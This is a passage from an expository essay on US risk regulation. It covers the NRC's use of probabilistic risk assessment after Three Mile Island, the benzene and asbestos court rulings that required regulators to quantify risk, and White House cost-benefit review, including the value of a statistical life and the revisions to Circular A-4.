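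In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, though it still supported wider use of the method. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the agency's staff (not the Lewis who chaired the review), sent the statement to an appeal board considering a proposed plant in Kansas, along with a staff survey of how the agency had used the study. The staff identified only three uses that needed reconsideration, but conceded that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainty. The estimate had therefore probably reassured people more than it had influenced licensing decisions.

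### Why Three Mile Island revived the method

Wellock writes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) "was dead. For two months." On 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The control panel indicated the valve was closed, the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

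The accident cast doubt on the study's headline estimate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. Around 60 reactors were running in the years after the report appeared, so at that rate the chance of a meltdown within the first three and a half years was about 1%. At the top of the study's margin of error, it was about 5%. However, one accident cannot settle a probability, and the reactor was of a different design from the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed.

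The study was much more successful at identifying weak points. Reactor safety work had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen and Levine found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules still did not reflect this finding. The following year, a small leak and a series of human errors destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. Bartel notes that the study had not identified the exact sequence and had not foreseen that operators would turn off pumps because of a misleading reading. But it had directed attention to the right kind of accident, and official inquiries into Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment.

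The accident also made the method useless for promoting nuclear power. *Safe Enough?*, Wellock's 2021 book on nuclear power and accident risk, describes how experts developed these tools both to regulate plants and to persuade the public that nuclear power was safe. He thinks the method improved once it no longer had to persuade the public. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes the book's account of a later failure, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, when a relief valve stuck open "just like at Three Mile Island". Two operators ran down to locked basement rooms, opened the padlocks and chains, and restarted the pumps by hand. A fault tree can include a stuck valve fairly easily, but it is much harder to estimate the probability that operators will manage a recovery like this.

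### Safety goals and the owner's calculation

In 1986, after workshops and public comment, the NRC adopted safety goals that defined acceptable risk. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer. Rasmussen's summary put an American's yearly chance of accidental death at 1 in 1,600, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 1.6 million a year. Engineers usually work with a simpler substitute, a chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The commissioners could have chosen 1% or 0.01%, and a member of the public can dispute that choice without knowing how often valves fail. The goals guided the agency's rule-making, but no plant had to prove that it met them.

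Risk assessment sometimes led to stricter rules. The study identified a loss of all electrical power as an important route to a meltdown, and in 1988 the NRC finally issued a rule on it. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and techniques allowed. This was meant to complement the older approach of requiring several independent layers of protection, which would still be in place if a calculation was wrong.

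Plant owners gained the most from a guide that the NRC issued in 1998. An owner that wants to change the terms of its licence, perhaps to test a backup pump less often, can calculate how much the change adds to the chance of core damage. The NRC generally treats an increase of less than 1 in a million a year as very small. It will consider larger increases, up to 1 in 100,000 a year, if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. A plant at 5 in 100,000 could add 5 in a million, raising its calculated chance of core damage by a tenth, and still be considered. The NRC sets these thresholds and reviews the application, but the owner builds and runs the model of its plant.

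### Who can argue with a fault tree?

The best argument for the method is that the study's results surprised the people who paid for it. The commissioners had expected it to confirm a meltdown probability of one in a million, a figure that had rested on expert opinion since the 1950s. Their own team reported a probability about fifty times higher and found the main dangers in places where few had looked. Expert judgment alone had left beliefs about both unchanged for almost twenty years. The method can also help a plant's owner spend its maintenance budget better by identifying which pump matters most, whether or not the overall probability estimate is right.

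Opponents of nuclear power lost some of their influence as a result. Anyone could read the 1957 estimate of 3,400 deaths and quote it at a public meeting. To contest the meltdown probability of 1 in 20,000, an objector needed engineers who could find a faulty input among thousands. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had the expertise to produce its own technical review, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). In a 2000 report, the group argued that plant risk assessments assumed workers were far less likely to make mistakes than operating experience showed. It could make that criticism because the assessments stated their inputs explicitly. But few towns near a reactor have a reliability engineer, and even Lewis and colleagues, who had a year and the agency's full cooperation, struggled to follow the Reactor Safety Study.

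The nuclear industry had plenty of engineers, and after Three Mile Island it began its own large research programme on severe accidents. By 1984 the programme had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had calculated. Bartel notes that these conclusions were part of an effort to prevent new rules. They may have been right, since a 1990 NRC study of five plants, with 15 more years of data, also found reactors safer than Rasmussen had. Still, companies that could afford such calculations could take part in the argument in a way that people living near their plants could not.

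The 1979 withdrawal shows that outsiders could challenge the study successfully, though they needed the chairman of a House committee to get a review. Their success was limited, because the NRC disowned the study's total risk estimate and summary but kept the method that made future disputes a matter for specialists.

### The 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump issued the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the cost. The order requires the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers, and streamline public hearings. It also calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks".

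A cut-off is defensible because engineers cannot design against everything, and money spent on negligible dangers cannot go toward serious ones. But small changes in an estimate near the cut-off can decide whether an accident is considered at all. The order gives no figure, so suppose the NRC chose one in a million a year. The accident in the worked example, estimated at 1 in 10 million, would drop out of the assessment. Including the common-cause failure would put it just above the cut-off, and the owner would have to deal with it. The Atomic Energy Commission had likewise excluded the worst accidents as not credible, before its own study found meltdowns more likely than it had believed.

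One proposal under the order would replace judgment with fixed limits for routine radiation. At present, plants and hospitals must keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" even when under the legal maximum. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to drop this duty, keep the maximum doses, and require stronger precautions as workers' exposures approach them. "We're just removing the ambiguity," said its chairman, Ho Nieh. That ambiguity also gives inspectors a reason to ask for more from a plant already within the limits.

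The order required final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. By early September the NRC had proposed nearly all of them, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. In October it completed what it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants for commercial licences can now rely on analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has demonstrated, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety. Congress created the NRC to separate regulation from promotion, but more of the evidence may now come from departments that are trying to get reactors built.

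The NRC has also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts whom Epler was advising in 1969. A rule the agency announced in November 2026 limits their reviews to new kinds of reactor and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. Epler's warning concerned the shutdown system of ordinary reactors, and the manufacturers insisted that the accident he feared was not credible. The committee could still review a warning like his as an emerging safety issue if somebody recognised it as one.

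## Benzene and asbestos: courts require regulators to show a number

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its own safety goals and could decide how far to rely on its own calculations. Agencies that regulate toxic chemicals have had less freedom, because companies can ask a court to strike down a rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court told one of these agencies that it must find a risk large enough to matter before regulating, and risk estimates have been central to these disputes ever since.

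### The benzene limit

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets exposure limits for American workplaces. From 1971 it limited benzene, an industrial chemical and a component of gasoline, to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. By 1976 government researchers considered it proven that benzene causes leukaemia, though the evidence came mainly from much higher exposures. In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

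OSHA did not estimate how many workers were dying from benzene exposure under the old limit. Under its policy on carcinogens, it presumed that no dose was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and then set the new limit as low as industry could manage without serious financial harm. It expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year running costs to reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. The rule exempted gas stations, which employed more than 795,000 people.

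A federal appeals court struck down the new limit, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, and no majority shared all of its reasoning. The Occupational Safety and Health Act defines a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful employment. Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. Before issuing a standard, OSHA therefore had to find that a workplace posed a "significant risk" that the standard could reduce. It had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, and it could not rely on a general policy on carcinogens instead.

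Stevens left OSHA to decide what counts as significant, but he gave two illustrations. If the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Although these odds differ by a factor of a million and only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, OSHA used one in a thousand, over a working lifetime, as its guide in later rules.

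By that guide, even the industry's estimate was not obviously trivial. An industry witness had calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which is 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or one worker in 2,000. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate as too low and offered none of its own.

### The burden of proof

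The ruling shifted power mainly by placing the burden of proof on the agency. Suppose that 7 in every 1,000 workers not exposed to a chemical die of leukaemia, and that exposure raises the figure to 8. Researchers who followed 1,000 exposed workers for life would expect 8 deaths, but even if the chemical were harmless, chance alone would produce 8 or more about 40% of the time. Their study could not show either that the chemical kills one worker in a thousand or that it is safe. The agency could then lower the exposure limit if the company had to prove safety, but not if the agency had to prove danger. The side without the burden of proof wins whenever the evidence is inconclusive, and this would matter just as much if a government had to persuade a court to block an AI model.

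The evidence on low doses of benzene was weak. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where the researchers expected 0.2. Apparently, none of the three had been exposed to more than 9 ppm of benzene. Chance would produce a result like this in about one in 900 studies. But all three had probably handled other potential carcinogens, and the researchers found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposure to benzene.

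Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, pointed out that OSHA had heard 95 witnesses and gathered more than 50 volumes of evidence before concluding that benzene was dangerous at low doses but that nobody could yet say how dangerous. He believed Congress had written the Act for that situation and that the plurality was making workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. He thought any estimate for low doses would depend on arbitrary assumptions, so requiring one would either paralyse the agency or force it to "deceive the public" with figures too speculative to support a realistic assessment. He saw some hope, however, in the plurality's concession that OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

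### What OSHA did next

OSHA produced the number, but a campaign newsletter on the EJnet website complained that the agency took five years to build the new case, using data available as early as 1976. OSHA's *Benzene* rule (1987) set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours and 5 ppm for short periods, the same figures as in 1978. It took effect in December 1987, almost ten years after the original rule. Those limits still apply, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

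The delay probably affected fewer workers than the size of the industry suggests, because many plants were already below the new limit. In figures the petrochemical industry reported for 1970–1975, only 60 of 496 exposed workers were above 1 ppm.

The new analysis gave OSHA the legal right to act, but the agency set the limit at 1 ppm because it considered that the lowest level industry could feasibly achieve. *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygiene magazine *The Synergist*, notes that OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm. That is ten times the risk in Stevens's gasoline example, so a limit based on that example alone would have been much lower.

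The benzene ruling left open whether OSHA also had to prove that a rule's benefits justified its costs, as the industry had wanted. The Supreme Court answered that question in 1981, in a case about cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. The justices held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible". OSHA still had to show a significant risk, but it did not have to show that the health benefits of reducing that risk were worth the cost.

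Regulators could still struggle to show a significant risk. A Justice Department brief describes OSHA's 1985 decision on dust in cottonseed oil mills. The medical experts all agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance, and all recommended medical checks, partly to collect the evidence needed to estimate the risk accurately. But OSHA applied the benzene test and found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could reduce.

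### Toothpicks and the asbestos ban

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates chemicals under a different statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which originally required it to weigh costs. The Act let the agency restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but only by the least burdensome means that gave adequate protection. After ten years of work, the EPA issued its *Asbestos* rule (1989), which banned almost all asbestos products in stages. The agency estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved further in the future. It put the cost at $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes.

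Companies challenged the ban, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had first struck down the benzene limit, overturned most of it. Judge Jerry E. Smith, who wrote the opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, used the EPA's figures to divide the cost of banning each product by the number of lives the ban would save.

| Product | Estimated cost of ban | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost per life |
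|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |

Regulators compare such figures with the value of a statistical life, the sum they are willing to spend to prevent one expected death. These figures were far above any value then in use. Smith remarked that toothpicks could be expected to kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, roughly twice as many as the three bans would save. He thought the EPA's willingness to spend $23.7 million to save a third of a life showed that its economic review had been meaningless.

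His criticism was strong for these three products, but the cost per life depended on whether it was calculated for each product or for the whole rule. Dividing the cost of the whole rule by all the lives it would save gives between $2 million and $5.4 million per life, which looks much more reasonable. Banning asbestos in brakes would have saved most of those lives. Smith found the EPA's work on brakes its most impressive, but he rejected that ban too, because the agency had not adequately studied whether brakes without asbestos would cause more road deaths. The toothpick comparison also left out that people choose to use toothpicks and can see them, while a construction worker may not know that a pipe contains asbestos.

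Smith's demand for more analysis did more lasting damage to the EPA's authority. The agency had compared a total ban with doing nothing. He held that it should also have considered the options in between, such as warning labels and controls on use, and shown that each was inadequate before choosing a ban. Courts review rules under this Act for "substantial evidence", which Smith, using the Supreme Court's description, said requires "something less than the weight of the evidence". Despite that lenient wording, the EPA would in practice have had to estimate the costs and benefits of every serious alternative, and any company could then look for an option the agency had missed.

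Legal scholar Rachel Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter after the ruling, and that the EPA did not try again to ban a chemical under it. The agency had failed to ban asbestos despite decades of evidence that it killed workers, so it had little reason to expect success with less-studied chemicals.

### Policy choices inside the science

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a National Research Council report known as the Red Book, distinguished risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Congress had asked for the study because of disputes about how agencies judged carcinogens. The report divided assessment into four steps. For benzene, scientists would ask whether the chemical causes cancer, how the number of cases rises with the dose, and how much benzene workers breathe, and would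 then combine the answers into an estimate of the harm, stating its uncertainties. Officials would use that estimate, along with costs, feasibility and the law, to choose an exposure limit.

The distinction keeps an official who dislikes a rule from quietly changing the estimate of the danger. But the committee thought assessment still involved policy. It listed dozens of points where data are lacking and an assessor must choose an assumption, and it wanted agencies to publish guidelines for these choices in advance. It also advised against moving assessment to a separate institution.

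The second step can depend heavily on one assumption. Researchers might find 100 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at 100 ppm and have no data on lower doses. If the risk rises in a straight line with the dose, 10 ppm would kill 10 workers in 1,000. If it rises with the square of the dose, 10 ppm would kill one. If the chemical is harmless below 20 ppm, 10 ppm would kill nobody. All three assumptions fit the data, so a scientist who picks one may also be deciding whether the agency can regulate.

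Legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that agencies routinely present such choices as scientific findings. She thought courts gave them good reason to, because judges tend to defer to an agency on technical questions, while an official who admits making a policy choice invites a lawsuit and a political fight. The pretence shuts out members of the public, who could argue about how cautious the government should be but not about dose-response curves. It also wastes time, because agencies commission research on questions that research cannot answer.

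The history of benzene supports her. OSHA openly relied on a cautious policy in 1978 and lost in court, then returned with a risk estimate and kept the same limit. Marshall had predicted something similar, warning that the agency might have to deceive the public. The asbestos case supports her less well, because the EPA had supplied many numbers and the court used them against it. Technical detail may discourage some judges from second-guessing an agency, but it also gives a determined opponent more to attack.

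### The argument for judicial review

Stevens had a serious answer to critics of his test, which was that OSHA's policy would have given unelected officials power that Congress had not clearly granted. Employers used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens. Under the policy, testimony that a substance probably caused cancer at some dose would have let the agency regulate it almost to the limit of what an industry could afford, even if every expert considered the remaining risk tiny. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed, writing that "Perfect safety is a chimera".

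Spending on trivial risks can also lead to deaths. In 1976, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations observed that a firm forced to spend without limit on one hazard has less money for others, including deadlier ones. A court that asks for a rough estimate makes an agency consider this tradeoff. Workers can use the estimate too, since a union can cite OSHA's own prediction of 10 deaths per 1,000 to argue that 1 ppm is still too high.

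These are good arguments for the benzene test as Stevens described it, because he asked for neither an exact probability nor scientific certainty. They are much weaker arguments for the asbestos ruling. By 1991 nobody could seriously call asbestos a trivial risk, and the court wanted a complete comparison of alternatives as well as evidence of danger. Companies that profit from delay have an interest in drawing out that comparison.

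### The 2016 law and the 2026 rulings

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act and removed the least-burdensome requirement. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs, and consider them only when choosing restrictions. This resembles the Red Book's division between risk assessment and risk management. But courts still require substantial evidence, and the EPA must use the best available science.

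In March 2024, the EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies were still importing. The rule covers brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that chlorine plants use, with phase-out periods of months to years (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). The EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but abandoned the effort that July.

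Before the Fifth Circuit decided the challenges to that ban, it struck down another of the EPA's 2024 rules, which restricted the solvent methylene chloride. In 2020 the EPA had evaluated 53 uses of the solvent and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the court threw out both the rule and the risk finding behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) adds that the judges sharply criticised the EPA's method of assessing risk and found that the agency had not used the best available science. *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* (Hitchcock, 2026), written for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, objects that the ruling puts consumers and workers at risk from a chemical linked to cancer and brain damage. Judges can still reject the EPA's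 finding that a risk is unreasonable, even though Congress removed costs from that decision.

The asbestos ban survived for a different reason. On 19 November 2026 Judge Kurt Engelhardt, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), dismissed every challenge because no challenger had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy. The chemical industry associations had not shown which companies were members when they filed. The steelworkers' union wanted more protection for people who handle asbestos gaskets, but Gelman notes that it described thousands of these workers without naming any. A firefighters' union cited federal data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at twice the general rate, but the court called its claim of increased risk conjecture. The ban remains in force,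 although the judges never considered the EPA's evidence for it.

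## White House review and the price of a life

The courts in the benzene and asbestos cases could demand numbers only from an agency that somebody had sued. On 17 February 1981, four weeks after taking office, President Ronald Reagan demanded them from many agencies at once by signing Executive Order 12291. An executive order is a President's instruction to the executive branch and cannot override a statute.

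### Reagan's order

Reagan's order barred an agency from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. The agency also had to choose the objective with the largest net benefits and the least costly way of reaching it. For every major rule, usually one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, it had to write a regulatory impact analysis. It could not publish the rule until the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) had finished its review. Congress had created OIRA, a small unit of the President's budget office, in 1980, largely to reduce federal paperwork.

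Presidents Ford and Carter had already asked for economic studies of expensive rules. The Cato Institute's *Harnessing Regulation*, written soon after the order, noted that Reagan's programme went much further because a rule now had to pass the test. It also noted that nobody had explained how a rule could pass when many costs and benefits cannot be quantified. Agencies had to describe such effects but could not include them in the total.

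The order was part of a campaign to relieve business of regulation, as *Reagan Orders Cost-Benefit Analysis of Regulations* (1981), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, explained. According to an early administration report, also in the Reagan Library, more than 180 "regulatory relief" initiatives could bring one-time savings of $15 billion to $18 billion and almost $6 billion a year after that. Calculating the net benefits would have required subtracting the value of any protection that people lost.

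Agency heads formally kept the power to make rules that Congress gives them, but a toxicologist at the EPA who wanted a stricter limit now had to convince the agency's economists, who then had to convince OIRA's. Porter's account of weak officials who adopt strict rules to protect themselves fits this case poorly, since the most powerful official in the government was imposing a rule on his subordinates. Reagan had only a few dozen reviewers, who could not master toxicology, mine engineering and car design but could compare totals in dollars.

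Much of the early review happened out of public view, and critics suspected that companies used OIRA to reopen arguments they had lost at the agencies. By 1986 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had tested procedures with the EPA for handling OIRA's contacts with outsiders, according to its memorandum to agency heads (OMB, 1986). The same year a federal judge ruled that OMB could not use its review to delay a rule past a deadline set by Congress.

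### From "outweigh" to "justify"

President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still the basis of White House review. An agency must now make a "reasoned determination" that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and it may count effects that are hard to quantify, including fairness.

The EPA's 2001 limit on arsenic in drinking water, issued under a statute with similar wording, shows why it matters whether benefits must "justify" costs or outweigh them. The agency put the cost at roughly $200 million a year and the benefits it could price at $140 million to $198 million. The rule would probably have failed if its benefits had to outweigh its costs in dollars. The EPA decided that the benefits justified the costs because its dollar estimate left out several illnesses that arsenic may cause but that the agency could not price.

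Clinton's order also made review more open. OIRA must give written reasons when it sends a rule back and keep a public log of its contacts with outsiders, and the agency must identify the changes OIRA suggested. OIRA normally has 90 days to review a rule. Only the President, or the Vice President acting for him, can settle a dispute between OIRA and an agency. Nobody can sue to enforce the order.

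People disagree about how much the test itself changed. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group critical of the system, thinks Clinton's order looks more like Reagan's than like Ford's or Carter's. Another of its articles contrasts Benjamin Franklin's list of pros and cons, which hardly anyone objects to, with a formal method that tries to price everything and find the efficient level of regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* treats the analysis as one of several inputs to a decision. President Obama reaffirmed the 1993 test in a 2011 order.

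Two former Obama administration officials disagreed about who had gained power. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, wrote afterwards that the office mostly gathers comments from other departments and that economic analysis is seldom the main issue. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who headed the EPA's policy office in 2009 and 2010, said that OIRA held rules well past its deadlines and gave the EPA little say over which ones went forward. Both accounts suggest that the President's staff gained more power than economists did. In September 2011 Obama told the EPA to withdraw a stricter limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens. The Supreme Court had held ten years earlier that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets that limit.

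### What $10 million buys

In analyses of rules that protect health, the largest benefit is often the number of deaths prevented multiplied by the value of a statistical life. Economists usually estimate that value from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year, and workers will accept that risk for an extra $1,000 a year. Ten thousand of them would together receive $10 million, and on average one of them would die. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives the same answer:

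$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million.

The figure is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. It does not mean that any of these workers would agree to die for $10 million, that the sum would compensate a family, or that rescuers should abandon a trapped miner once they have spent that much. It also does not measure what a person is worth to anyone else.

It does depend on how much money people have. Take a worker with wealth w who faces a risk p of dying, and who values money only while she is alive. Write u(w) for the value to her of being alive with that wealth, and u′(w) for the value of one more dollar. Her expected well-being is (1 − p)u(w). It stays the same when a small increase in risk comes with just enough extra pay, and the ratio of that pay to that risk is

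u(w) / [(1 − p) × u′(w)].

A richer worker demands more money to accept the same risk of death, because she has a better life to lose and gains less from another dollar. If a poor worker accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk for $300 because he needs the money badly, the implied value of a statistical life is $3 million. US agencies apply an average to everybody, which avoids valuing poor people's lives below rich people's.

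Jobs differ in more than danger, so researchers use statistics to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of education, experience and industry. They still have to assume that workers know the risks and have other offers. People who choose dangerous work may also mind danger less than a child's parents do. In 2003 the budget office noted that most estimates fell between about $1 million and $10 million per statistical life. The EPA long used a central value of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars.

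That range is wide enough to change the outcome in many cases. If a rule cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 50 million people, it prevents 500 deaths a year. The benefit is $5 billion if a life is valued at $10 million and $500 million if it is valued at $1 million. If the rule costs $3 billion, whoever picks the value decides whether the rule passes.

### The discount for older people

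Fine particles from power plants and engines, which people breathe deep into their lungs, kill mostly older people. In 2002 the EPA analysed Clear Skies, President George W. Bush's bill on power-plant pollution. Alongside its main estimate, the agency published an alternative that valued a statistical life at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for those over 70. The 37% reduction for older people came from a British survey about road safety.

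Suppose a rule prevents 1,000 early deaths, 800 of them among people over 70. With a single value of $3.7 million, the benefit is $3.7 billion. With the lower value for older people, it is

800 × $2.3 million + 200 × $3.7 million = $2.58 billion,

so a rule costing $3 billion would pass on the first calculation and fail on the second.

The discount was poorly supported even by the standards of the economists who used it. The case for it is that someone who dies at 80 loses fewer years than someone who dies at 30. But the value of a statistical life is supposed to reflect what people will pay to reduce their own risk, and research had not clearly shown that this amount falls with age. An 80-year-old may value her remaining years very highly, and she has fewer reasons to save her money.

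Opponents called the adjustment the "senior death discount", and older people protested at EPA meetings with signs offering themselves at 37% off. In May 2003 the EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would not use it in its decisions. John Graham, then head of OIRA, told agencies to stop using it. Anyone could understand and resent the discount because the EPA had published it as a single percentage, whereas few of the protesters could have challenged an epidemiologist's estimate of how many people soot kills.

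### Is the bias in the method or in its use?

Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman made the best-known case against the method in *Priceless* (2004). They argued that pricing life or health confuses what people accept as workers with what they want as citizens. An analyst values the risk to a roofer who takes extra pay for a dangerous job at the same rate as the risk to a family living downwind of a smelter, even though only the roofer agreed to the risk. They also argued that, in practice, people overlook effects without a price. An agency may report net benefits of minus $50 million and add a page about ruined wetlands, but people will remember the $50 million. They wanted officials to make openly moral and political judgments, as Congress does when it pays for an army.

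Sunstein, who has defended cost-benefit analysis in several books, argues that without it people worry too much about vivid dangers and neglect less dramatic ones. If one rule costs $100 million for each death it prevents and another costs $1 million, moving $100 million from the first to the second saves 99 more people. He has also argued that a single value of life can hurt the poor when they pay for their own protection, because it makes them buy more safety than they want and leaves them less money for food or rent. Sunstein recognises that this argument fails when somebody else pays, and the owner of the smelter may well do so.

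The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore took a third position in *Retaking Rationality* (2008). They agreed that analysts had tilted cost-benefit analysis against regulation, for example by counting a rule's harmful side effects and ignoring its helpful ones. They blamed this partly on environmental groups, which had rejected the method on principle and left industry to shape it. They wanted those groups to join the technical arguments and correct the errors.

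Leaded gasoline is a good test of all three positions. In the early 1980s Reagan's task force on regulatory relief considered loosening the limits on lead. EPA analysts then estimated that cutting the permitted lead by about 90% would cost about $600 million in 1986, mostly for refining, and produce benefits of nearly $8 billion. Three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, whose link to lead was a recent and less certain finding. Without them, the benefits were still about $1.9 billion, roughly three times the cost, from healthier children, cheaper car maintenance, better fuel economy and less of other pollutants. Reagan, who had signed Order 12291, was President when the EPA issued the stricter rule in 1985.

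This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method always favours industry, but in 2005 Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey pointed to an earlier decision. The EPA first ordered refiners to reduce lead in gasoline in 1973, when the evidence that it harmed people was disputed and few of the benefits could be priced. A federal court upheld that rule in 1976 as a reasonable precaution. Over the next few years, a national survey found that lead levels in Americans' blood fell as the use of lead in gasoline fell. The 1985 analysis relied on that evidence. If the EPA had needed a favourable calculation in 1973, it would probably have had neither the rule nor much of the data that later showed the rule was worthwhile.

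Revesz and Livermore have the strongest argument here, although their remedy depends on evidence that may have to come from an earlier decision made with less calculation. OIRA can also push for regulation. In 2001 Graham publicly urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats, which cause heart disease, and the agency did so in 2003.

### Three turns in Circular A-4

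OIRA tells agencies how to do their analyses in a guidance document called Circular A-4. The version that Graham's office issued in September 2003 barred agencies from adjusting the value of a statistical life for age, though they could also present estimates based on years of life. That version stayed in effect for twenty years, under four presidents.

Revesz became head of OIRA under President Biden, and his office replaced the circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists the main changes. The default discount rate became 2%, instead of the 3% and 7% agencies had used, so distant benefits counted for more. Agencies could include effects outside the United States, which matters most for climate change. They could also give more weight to gains and losses among poorer people. Under the suggested formula, a $100 loss to someone on half the median income counted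 as about $264.

Shapiro, in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, judges that these changes generally made the analysis more favourable to regulation. Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had called for withdrawing the draft in favour of technical updates with bipartisan support. Joseph Cordes, an economist and one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, supports a revision in light of newer research, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

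Eleven days into his second term, President Trump issued an order directing the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 text (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). He also revoked the Biden order that had prompted the revision. That order aimed to widen public participation, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

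The same deregulation order departs from cost-benefit analysis altogether. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten to repeal, and the total cost of new regulations in the 2025 fiscal year had to be well below zero after counting repeals. This limit counts costs but not benefits, so a rule that costs $100 million and saves $1 billion uses up as much of an agency's allowance as one that costs the same and saves nothing.

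In October 2025 the budget office also shortened its review of deregulatory actions to 28 or 14 days, depending on complexity, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). Repealing a protection can do as much harm as failing to adopt it, so a shorter review is hard to defend on cost-benefit grounds.

### Review reaches the independent agencies

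Congress made some regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly independent of the President. Clinton's 1993 order required them to share their plans but exempted their rules from White House review. Trump's Executive Order 14215 ended that exemption in February 2025. It covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its decisions on monetary policy. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) then explained how these agencies should comply with the 1993 order.

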